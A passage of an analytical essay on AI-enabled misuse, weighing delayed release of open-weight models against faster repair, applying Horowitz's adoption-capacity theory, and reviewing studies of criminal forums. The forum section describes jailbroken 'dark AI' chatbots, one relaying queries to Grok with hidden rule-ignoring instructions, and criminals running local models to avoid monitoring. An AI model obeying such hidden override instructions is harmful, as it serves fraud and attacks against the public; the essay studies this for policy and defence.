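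She also acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the security of critical infrastructure too difficult to overhaul. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is not optimistic that society could adapt. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines that escape human control.

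Toner's position is closer to that of Hendrycks's group than it first appears. She describes them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner, in turn, welcomes some friction. They disagree mostly about how much control to build. Hendrycks and colleagues would track every advanced chip. Toner thinks this could help a government keep count of the few organisations able to train frontier models, but would be useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

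Toner has the better argument on hacking, because defenders can repair software and because hacking skills are so widely useful that they are hard to restrict. The case for denying access is stronger where a defence would take many years to develop, as it might against some engineered pathogens. Even there, the reasons for trying to deny access are stronger than the evidence that anyone could keep doing it.

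### What society can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes preparation in more detail. It traces harm from AI through five stages: a developer creates an ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restriction acts on the first two stages, while adaptation takes as given which abilities exist and who has them, and acts on the other three.

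If someone plans to attack a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, perhaps because AI tools have already found and repaired the flaw it relies on. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients, and a city that has practised restarting its grid will recover sooner.

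The gains from defence and remedy outlast the restriction, but they also make it less valuable because there is less harm left to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues see restriction as a complement to defence and remedy, and recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually so that society has time to adjust.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect control to become less practical as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Some of these developers will leave out safeguards, and some countries will allow it.

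Without deliberate effort, adaptation doesn't happen or happens too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures the result and begins again. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Carrying out the response is often the slowest part. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Organisations may lack money or staff, and some measures work only if several countries take them together. An adaptation buffer of a few months is very short by comparison, so most of the useful work done in that time has to be planned and funded beforehand.

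### How much a delay is worth

An invented example shows why delay and repair depend on each other. Suppose 10,000 systems are exposed to a new method of attack, and attackers will eventually hit every system still exposed when they get the method. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining exposed systems each month, 66% are still exposed after 4 months and 28% after 12. If defenders fix nothing, all 10,000 are still exposed whenever the attackers get the method, and the delay only postpones the harm.

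| What defenders do | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Fix 10% of the remainder each month | 66% | 28% |
| Fix 20% of the remainder each month | 41% | 7% |
| Fix 10% a month, but a fifth of systems can't be repaired | 72% | 43% |
| Fix 10% a month, while new flaws expose another 300 systems each month | 76% | 50% |

The lag Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* would leave about half of the systems exposed at the 10% repair rate. Doubling the delay from four months to eight would cut exposure from 66% to 43%. Doubling the speed of repair would cut it to 41% with the delay still at four months. A government that can't hold back open models for longer can therefore reduce exposure about as much by helping people repair systems faster.

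Each extra month also achieves less than the one before. The first month protects 1,000 systems and the thirteenth only 282, but honest users lose the same access in both. If large technology companies repair their systems first and hospitals repair theirs last, the 28% of systems still exposed after a year could account for most of the possible harm. Patch lag, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as an argument for denial, has the same effect as the unrepairable fifth in the table, because no delay protects a machine that nobody will ever update.

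Defenders also have to deal with newly discovered flaws while they are still repairing old ones. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some people called "Black October". He takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but he expects the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off. Finding these flaws is still progress, since many of them were presumably in the software all along.

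### Whether defenders used their head start

Project Glasswing is a test of the case for delay, because it gave some companies Mythos Preview months before anything similar was widely available. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to compare large American technology firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian firms outside it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. They disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so they made many more repairs overall. These results are compatible with Aspen Digital's finding that AI has sped up discovery but not repair.

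Firms without access also benefited. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the code of firms with access and more in the code of other firms. The model had apparently taken over some of their work, so they looked for flaws elsewhere.

Mosk's results do not show that attacks became rarer. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change, so much of the fall could simply reflect the larger number of disclosures. A published repair can show attackers where to look, but the results suggest that the extra disclosures did not help them. Chinese and Russian firms may also differ from American ones in how they disclose flaws, for reasons unrelated to Mythos. And after a software company releases a repair, a hospital that uses the software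 still has to install it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers find and exploit them, and that nobody can reliably predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Giving such tools to defenders first reduces this risk for as long as only defenders have them.

Anyone who claims that a restriction buys time should be able to say which attackers it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between the release of a closed model and an open equivalent, the time a skilled attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time it takes to put protection in place. An attacker who steals a login in the first week faces almost no delay, even if open models are half a year behind. The paper proposes a demanding but sensible test, which requires anyone claiming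 that a restriction buys time to name the groups it affects, list the substitutes open to each, and state what protection can be ready by what date.

A restriction meant to buy time also needs a condition for lifting it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the same ability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is when the model is released. An open release can add to that resilience by letting defenders run and adapt the model on their own machines. Suppose a regulator in the example would accept 30% of systems remaining exposed. It could lift the restriction after about eleven and a half months if defenders fix 10% of the still-exposed systems each month, or after about five and a half if they fix 20%. If a fifth of all systems can't be repaired, it would have to wait almost twenty months at the slower rate, far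 longer than the lag Barry measured.

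## What decides whether an attacker can use a new capability

An attacker who obtains a powerful tool still has to pay to use it, find people who can work with it and change how the rest of the group operates. Armies and terrorist groups have faced the same problems with new weapons, some of which spread slowly even though they cost almost nothing.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts a military innovation, and how fast it spreads, depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Adoption capacity is an actor's ability to meet both demands. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory concerns new ways of fighting more than new machines. A navy that buys an aircraft carrier, for example, has not adopted carrier warfare until it can launch and recover aircraft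 at sea and coordinate them with its other ships.

### Money and the ability to reorganise

Financial intensity is how much money it takes to adopt an innovation and how far that spending is purely military. The price of each unit matters most. Civilian uses lower the intensity because companies pay for much of the development and sell the result widely. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives railways as an example. Nineteenth-century merchants wanted to ship goods quickly, so dense rail networks developed around the world, which made it hard for any country to keep a lasting military advantage from railways.

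Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change its skills, routines and structure to use an innovation. It is much harder to measure. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes three indicators that Horowitz uses for armed forces. He reads internal documents to see how broadly a force defines its main task, since one that identifies with a particular weapon will struggle to give it up. He uses budgets to see how much the force spends on experiments. He also counts the years since the country last changed regime or lost a major war, because organisations left undisturbed for a long time tend to become rigid. He estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first force that used it.

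An actor has to meet both requirements to succeed:

> money available ≥ money required, and organisational capital available ≥ organisational capital required

To use a new capability, an organisation needs both money and the ability to change. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, lay out what Horowitz expects from each combination of the two.

| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
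|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads fast, and the first user's lead is short (chemical weapons) | Spreads at a medium pace and threatens established powers (blitzkrieg, suicide bombing) |
| **Expensive** | Spreads at a medium pace and favours established powers (nuclear weapons) | Spreads slowly, and the first user's lead is long (carrier warfare) |

Restricting an AI model makes it harder or more expensive to obtain, but doesn't change how much an attacker must reorganise to use it. If Horowitz is right, restriction should matter most for attackers who already have a capable organisation and lack only the model.

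### Carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and strike on its own. Even after everyone understood this, few countries could copy it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for about twenty years and was only beginning to become competent. Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

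Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but demanded much less reorganisation, and even a crude bomb gave its owner enormous power. Cost was therefore the main barrier, which gave countries that were already strong an advantage. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on an alliance with the United States instead. As nuclear knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, the cost fell and more countries could build one. Of Horowitz's cases, this is the most favourable to restriction, because the hard part was getting the weapon.

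With suicide bombing, by contrast, the difficulty was organisational, not financial. The usual estimate for the materials of one bomb is $150, so almost any terrorist group could afford them. Groups had traditionally trained members to evade capture and resist interrogation, skills a suicide bomber does not need. To adopt suicide bombing, they had to recruit people willing to kill themselves, keep them committed, and accept losing trained members. Hamas eventually dealt with that loss by recruiting outsiders for single attacks and training them briefly. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who often attacked well-guarded targets, chose bombers from a specially trained elite.

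Some of the most experienced groups adopted suicide bombing late or never. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA never did. Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, adopted it almost two decades after the tactic appeared, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008). Horowitz suggests that Fatah's skill at hijackings and armed assaults narrowed its sense of purpose and gave more members the standing to block a new method. The IRA got around the recruitment problem by threatening drivers' families to make the drivers deliver car bombs. Horowitz does not count this as adoption because the drivers were not members.

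Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s but still sent operatives to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah. They studied its 1983 bombing of the American Marine barracks in Beirut and used what they learned in the 1998 attacks on two American embassies in East Africa. They were largely seeking tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pass on in person and seldom write down. A model that can coach a novice through an unfamiliar task might replace some of this contact, though it would help least with knowledge that nobody has recorded.

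Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested the organisational explanation on terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 823 groups, he analysed the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. In the simplest version of his statistical model, each additional decade of age roughly halved the odds that a group had used suicide bombing. Age mattered chiefly among religiously motivated groups, whose probability of adopting suicide bombing fell from 50% to 60% in their first five years to 27% by year fifteen and 15% by year twenty-two. For other groups, the probability never exceeded 7.5% in the first five years, and age made no statistically significant difference. Groups with links to al-Qaeda were also more likely to adopt suicide bombing, as one would expect if groups learned the method from each other.

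### Unable or unwilling

The defence scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed these data in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that the case does not support the theory. Their first objection is to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old, although it never had time to become bureaucratic. The variable actually records when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of those may have formed with suicide bombing already in mind.

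Gilli and Gilli also reject the assumption that every group had the same interest in suicide bombing. A group facing a heavily armoured army has more reason to try it than one whose targets are easy to shoot. *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* reports that after they added a measure of the enemy's armoured vehicles, the organisational variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to how hard those targets are to hit. He has a point, and the measure is crude. But his own measure, age, still can't distinguish rigid groups from groups that simply formed too early.

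The Yale reviewer's more general objection is that organisational capital is defined so loosely that an analyst may infer it from the outcome, concluding that a group had the capacity because it adopted the innovation. The theory also barely accounts for how badly an actor wants something. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite having one of the poorest economies in the world.

A gang may ignore a powerful AI model because it lacks the skill to use it, or because its old methods make enough money, as in the work-averse attacker model of Allodi and colleagues. In either case, restricting the model prevents little misuse for now. The difference matters because a gang can become willing to use the model within weeks if its old methods stop making money, whereas building a skilled team usually takes much longer. Low use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that attackers could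 not use it if they tried.

### Drones and the difficulty of copying weapons

The Gillis do not reject the role of organisation in general, and their own work on drones uses Horowitz's ideas. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) argue that using a military drone effectively is harder than buying one. A single advanced drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground to handle communications, computers and software. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in their account, learned to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk surveillance drone flew 3% of surveillance missions and helped to find and destroy 40% of Iraqi tanks. It could do this only because satellites relayed its images, command centres sorted them and fighter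 jets struck the targets.

Some researchers concluded that drone strikes would not spread widely. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, which Kreuzer wrote ten years after his first study of the subject, found a more mixed result. Long-range strategic drones had spread little, as adoption-capacity theory predicted, but small tactical drones were widely used in wars such as the one in Ukraine. Many armies that could not copy the American system found simpler uses for cheaper drones. Attackers who cannot run a sophisticated cyber operation may likewise do plenty of damage with a crude one, and an analyst who looks only for sophisticated operations would miss the crude ones.

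In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), the Gillis extend the argument to weapons that rivals try to imitate. They say weapons have become so complex that stolen plans are no longer enough to catch up. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers could do so cheaply by copying or stealing designs, especially now that military systems contain commercial parts. The Gillis' article in War on the Rocks gives the example of software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might ruin a mission, and a jet fighter runs on several million lines. Stolen plans do not provide the experience needed to find and fix those defects.

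Horowitz expects technologies with large commercial markets to spread quickly, while the Gillis put more emphasis on how complexity can cancel out that advantage. Both arguments apply to AI. A frontier model is hard to build from scratch, for much the same reasons the Gillis give. Once its weights are public, the model is easy to copy, and the attacker's difficulty lies in the rest of the operation.

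### Skill as the main cost of a cyber operation

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, examined what cyber operations cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm, discovered in 2010, that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plants. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. These figures are rough and retrospective, but the gap in spending is large enough to cast doubt on the common belief that attackers always have the advantage in cyberspace.

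Both sides spent most of their money on skilled people. The Belfer Center policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* explains that the attackers needed nuclear engineers as well as hackers, because they had to know how the centrifuges worked and which settings would damage them. Engineers had shared much of that knowledge with one another without storing it on any computer, so the attackers had to rely on expensive and risky human espionage. Breaking into an ordinary office network is far cheaper, since an intruder can often succeed without understanding anything outside the network.

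Slayton agrees with Horowitz that organisation matters more than technology. But while Horowitz asks how much an innovation demands of anyone who adopts it, Slayton thinks the balance between attacker and defender exists only for a particular pair of opponents and a particular goal. A gang competent enough to rob a badly run hospital, for example, may be far outmatched by a large bank. She also gives more weight to motive. The countries involved valued Iran's nuclear programme at something like $10 billion a year, so a cost of several hundred million was unlikely to deter them.

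The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objects that Stuxnet may be unusual. Slayton answers that it achieved what many states want, and points out that Russia caused power cuts in Ukraine through cyberattacks in 2015 and 2016. Stuxnet is a good guide to precise physical sabotage but a poor one to theft and extortion. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, finds that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why cyber operations played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

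In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, divides the requirements further into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. A force needs testers, system administrators, linguists, lawyers and staff who choose targets, as well as developers and operators. Its infrastructure includes servers for running attacks and networks for rehearsing them. Far more states have announced a military cyber command than have shown they can use one. Smeets's list largely supports Horowitz, who concentrates on the difficulty of a single change, but it also includes work that continues after a force has reorganised. An exploit may stop working once the software flaw it uses is fixed, so the force has to keep finding replacements.

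### Where an attack fails

A frontier model helps more with some things on Smeets's list than others, and how much it helps overall depends on where the attacker is weakest. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed: studying the target, breaking in, spreading through the network unnoticed, reaching the important system, and turning that access into money or damage. If the attacker has a 90% chance at four of them and a 10% chance at the other, the attack succeeds 6.6% of the time.

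| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 6.6% |
| One easy stage rises from 90% to 99% | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 7.2% |
| All four easy stages rise to 100% | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
| The hard stage rises from 10% to 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 33% |

Moderate help with the hard stage multiplies the result by five, while even perfect help with the four easy stages raises it only to 10%.

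Suppose two groups each have a 6.6% chance of success, and a new model helps only with breaking in. Experienced intruders who lack a working exploit might see their chance rise to 33%. For fraudsters who can already buy exploits but have no safe way of collecting the money, it would rise to only 7.2%. Denying both groups the model would therefore lower the intruders' chance by 26 percentage points and the fraudsters' by less than one. A test that measures only how well a model writes exploits would miss this difference.

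The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try and that the stages are independent. But an attacker can practise some stages, for example by testing an exploit on their own copy of the software. Ten independent tries with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, which would raise the chance of the whole attack succeeding to about 43%. Anthropic's thousand runs against OpenBSD suggest that cheap models are well suited to such work. Practising on a real bank's systems is much riskier, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Repetition also doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing fact about the target.

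Real success rates are hard to find. Slayton asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said the organisers did not collect such data because recording each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercises were too artificial to be a good source anyway. She doubts that anyone can predict an operation's chance of success with useful precision. The example can show why the weakest stage matters, but not how likely a real attack is to succeed.

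### AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz regards AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. His 2018 article compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, and he discussed the idea again in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He counts AI as a military innovation only when an armed force changes how it fights in order to use it, and in 2018 he thought no military use of AI had yet met that standard.

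How easily an organisation adopts AI therefore depends on the use. Project Maven, an American military programme that used image recognition to analyse drone video, sped up existing work and threatened nobody's position. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have displaced pilots, and the American military did not fund its production. Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance. Similarly, a criminal gang can use a model to polish its fraudulent emails without threatening any member's position, but if it wants to replace its hackers with software, it has to persuade them to accept the change or get rid of them.

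He wrote that if military AI resembles commercial AI, it should spread quickly and give early users only a short lead. But if the most useful systems come from secret military research, or require more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders could stay ahead much longer. He also noted that a trained system needs far less computing power to run than to create. A frontier model can therefore belong in both rows of his table, because it is expensive for the company that trains it but cheap to run for anyone who obtains a copy.

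The article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single limited task, which Horowitz expected to matter most to armed forces for the following two decades. Frontier models that write software, plan operations and use tools arrived well within that period. They raise a question he set aside: what happens to his theory when the innovation can do the organisation's work?

### An agent in place of the organisation

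Organisational capital is scarce because people take time to recruit and train, and because they defend their positions. A highly autonomous agent that could run all five stages of an attack would remove much of this difficulty. In Horowitz's table, skilled cyberattacks would move from the column that needs much reorganisation to the one that needs little. If each operation cost millions of dollars, rich states might be ahead, as with nuclear weapons. If a downloadable model on rented machines were enough, the pattern would be more like that of chemical weapons, and the first users would soon lose their lead.

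The theory's rule would still hold, but it would do little to predict which attackers couldn't use a new capability, since almost all of them would meet its organisational requirement. Sceptics who believe that attackers lack organisation more than tools would lose one of their best arguments, because a better model would be what a weak group lacked. Restricting access to that model could then prevent a lot of misuse, unless a freely available agent was good enough.

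But full replacement is hard to achieve. An agent can't read a centrifuge's settings if they exist only in an engineer's memory. It may be able to steal money but still need people to launder it. Horowitz also points out that commanders hesitate to use systems whose behaviour they can't predict or explain, and criminals have similar reasons to worry that an agent might leave traces or attack the wrong target. In the five-stage example, an agent that raised the four easy stages to 99% but left the hard one at 10% would succeed only 9.6% of the time. If it also raised the hard stage to 90%, it would succeed 86% of the time. Attackers might therefore gain very little from several generations of better models and then a great deal from the next, so a lack of misuse so far would be poor evidence about the following year.

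Newcomers may benefit more from a new capability than established groups. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany could narrow the gap because it had no large old fleet to replace. Similarly, a group with no hackers has no members who might resist using an AI agent because it threatens their status. A model that helps with only part of an attack tends to favour skilled groups, who can do the rest themselves, but one that can carry out the whole attack could favour people who have never done so.

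The predictions below about AI misuse by each kind of attacker apply Horowitz's theory, with the corrections that Gillis and Slayton suggest. Horowitz did not make these predictions himself. They cover two situations: a model that helps with some stages while people do the rest, and an agent that performs every digital stage. Evidence about real attackers could contradict them. For instance, the theory would be in doubt if unskilled criminals regularly completed serious intrusions with models that left them several difficult stages.

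| Attacker | Main obstacle | If a model helps with some stages | If an agent performs every digital stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled criminals | Skill at several stages | More fraud of familiar kinds but few serious intrusions; restriction prevents little | The largest gain in ability; restriction could prevent a lot if no cheap agent is good enough |
| Professional gangs | One or two hard stages, and satisfaction with methods that still pay | Quick adoption where the model fits existing work; restriction matters if the model solves their hardest stage | More attacks per member, though hackers whose work it replaces may resist |
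| Weaker states | Too few skilled staff | More espionage but little precise sabotage; restriction slows those that can't get a similar model elsewhere | Money can replace missing staff, so the gap with leading states narrows |
| Leading states | Old routines and rival departments | Larger and faster operations; restriction prevents little, because they can build or steal a model | Early access, but slow reorganisation around it |
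| Terrorist groups | Few specialists and attachment to familiar weapons | Older groups mostly keep to guns and bombs; young, well-connected groups experiment, usually without success | Serious cyberattacks come within reach; weapons that need laboratory work remain difficult |

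## How criminals use AI tools

These predictions are easiest to check for criminals, because many discuss their tools on forums that researchers can read. Until mid-2026, forum members mostly used AI to run familiar frauds on a larger scale and to speed up programming they could already do. Beginners who hoped AI would make them hackers were usually disappointed. Reports of AI-run break-ins in autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with these findings.

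Most of the forum evidence comes from three studies. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for AI-related words. The search words included "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads it found have little to do with AI. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covered far fewer threads but reached more exclusive places, including XSS and Exploit, which vet their members. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted AI terms in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network.

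| Study | Period | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025, with a later sample to July 2026 | 97,895 threads, of which they read 3,203 closely |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 threads on 21 forums, all read closely |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, searched for 32 AI terms |

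### What the market sells

The best-known products are "dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertise as free of safeguards and often as trained for crime. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them in 50 threads. WormGPT came up in 13 threads, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight, while 21 appeared only once or twice. Some vanished within months for lack of buyers. Experienced forum members dismissed many of the rest as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak (instructions that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

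The original WormGPT went on sale in 2023 and reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that EleutherAI had released two years earlier. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots that used the WormGPT name. One passed its customers' questions to Grok, xAI's commercial model, with hidden instructions to ignore its rules. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

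A product of this kind improves whenever its underlying model does, without any research by the seller, but it also inherits that model's weaknesses. xAI could disable the first variant by closing the account behind it, but Mistral cannot disable the second.

Sellers sometimes admit how little they add. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one much-reported criminal chatbot, who complained about their press coverage as they closed it down. The developers said their tool ran on GPT-J and that anyone could get results at least as good by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 investigation by Zilong Lin and others that found 212 criminal AI services drawing on only eight underlying services. That is the best available measure of how much of the market is repackaging, though it predates most of the models criminals now use.

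Individual advertisements give some idea of prices. One buyer on Dread offered $120 an hour for help choosing and setting up a model that would answer illegal questions. A seller in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person, or $75 for 90 of them. Another seller asked $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month, part of a wider trade in stolen and resold accounts. Developers also advertised custom work, such as software that phones victims and talks to them in a synthetic voice. These are advertised prices, and nobody knows how many sales followed.

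Most criminals do not use specialist AI products such as WormGPT. Dupont and colleagues found 61 threads in which people discussed legal AI tools. Of these, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek, 12 Claude and 11 Grok. The specialist products therefore offer little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, and shutting them down would hinder criminals very little.

### Help for people who can already program

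Skilled hackers have long written tools that others buy or rent, often with customer support. Free copies circulate once a tool has lost most of its value. A beginner can therefore get a working script without AI, and Hughes and colleagues found that these ready-made scripts still dominated the forums. A chatbot is a poor substitute because its code often fails and a beginner can't tell why.

People who already knew how to program got more out of chatbots. They used them to check errors, look up syntax and write routine code, much as they had used search engines and question-and-answer sites. Many of the success stories came from lawful work. One forum member had tried ten scripts for sorting email, and all had failed, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. When one member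 showed how he had used DeepSeek to disguise malicious software, another mocked the work, saying it would make a defender's job very easy.

Dupont and colleagues found similar opinions. One member of the forum Dread wrote that AI had made simple scripts and phishing emails a little easier to write, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge. A member of another forum, writing in French, worried about what beginners would do with such powerful tools. He said AI saved him a huge amount of time because he already had some experience.

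Hughes and colleagues argue that new forum members value belonging to a group of hackers as much as the knowledge they gain, so a chatbot replaces only part of what a forum gives them. Horowitz similarly found that terrorist groups learned suicide bombing largely through personal contact.

The main weakness in this evidence is that successful criminals may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that earlier innovations soon produced guides, services and boastful advertisements, and that they would expect the same from AI. This argument is convincing for tools aimed at beginners, which sellers need to advertise, but weaker for a gang that has found a profitable method and has good reason to hide it from competitors.

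### Fraud, spam and fake accounts

Hughes and colleagues found that AI most clearly helped businesses that already depended on volume. Some forum members fill websites with AI-written text to attract visitors and earn advertising money. Others sell AI-written e-books on popular topics, or use AI to make thousands of fake social media accounts behave more like people. Romance fraudsters can use a model to keep up conversations with more victims at once. One seller of fake sexual content said that answering messages in a cloned voice made customers more trusting.

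These schemes still take a lot of work. People edit the text, manage the accounts and slow down the automation so that platforms don't notice it. Many schemes bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, and the income falls as others copy them. AI also hurts some of these businesses. Google's AI summaries reduce traffic to spam websites, and romance fraudsters complain that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead.

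Sundriyal and colleagues looked at which stages of a fraud involve AI. They sorted the nine Dread communities into six stages, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds, and counted the posts and comments that mentioned AI.

| Stage | What members discuss | Mentions of AI | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
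| Acquisition | Stolen cards and data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Carrying out fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering money | 5 | 0.04% |

Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but 62% of all mentions were in the hacking community. The first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after the release, and the first in money laundering came after 27 months. The small size of those two communities doesn't explain the difference. If their members had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did, there would have been about 185 mentions instead of eight, and even at the general fraud community's rate there would have been about 30.

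Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has barely reached the operational side of fraud. The figures fit that conclusion well for laundering but less well for forged documents, where members mentioned AI about as often as in the general fraud community and twice as often as in the trade in stolen cards. Image generators are obviously useful to forgers. Word counts also measure only how often members discuss AI, and someone who writes every message to a victim with ChatGPT may never mention it in a discussion of bank security.

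If many frauds fail at laundering, a better model would add little to them, just as help with the easy stages added little in the earlier five-stage example. Dread's members are also highly specialised, with about 72% posting in only one stage. Of 50,761 accounts, 89 were active in all of the last three stages and at least one of the first three. A criminal who gets better at one stage therefore still depends on others for the rest.

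### Why criminals hesitate

Dupont and colleagues explain the slow uptake with Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. People hear of an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, use it, and then judge whether it was worthwhile. They adopt it faster if its advantages are obvious, it suits what they already do, and they can try it easily and watch others succeed. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity in the first half of 2025, with a small core of innovators and no widespread adoption.

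Criminals have trouble learning from each other because they can't trust sellers' claims, and many of the products are frauds. Forum members warned that OpenAI and Anthropic keep records and cooperate with the police, and that a criminal chatbot might be a police trap. One forum member suspected that the maker of an AI calling service could secretly collect the passwords his customers stole. Consultants, published case studies and investors help legitimate businesses overcome such doubts.

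Fear of surveillance deters criminals only from using models that a company hosts. It gives careful criminals a reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody can record what they ask. Several forum members recommended doing so for that reason.

The few innovators discussed chatbots that let a fraudster rehearse a call to a particular company, assistants that suggest arguments to call-centre staff while a victim is on the line, and agents that negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. In March 2025 the administrators of Exploit opened a section for AI after members complained that they were falling behind.

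Dupont and colleagues had a better view of skilled criminals than the other researchers did, but they still saw only what those criminals chose to write. Some of the people posting in the threads they studied may have been undercover analysts. Their data came from Flare Systems, a company that sells intelligence on criminals and employs one of the three researchers. That could have tempted them to exaggerate the threat, yet they reached a cautious conclusion and criticised the security industry for frightening its customers. One of their examples is a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, which claimed that AI was involved in 80% of ransomware. Security professionals quickly discredited the report.

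### How safeguards slow beginners

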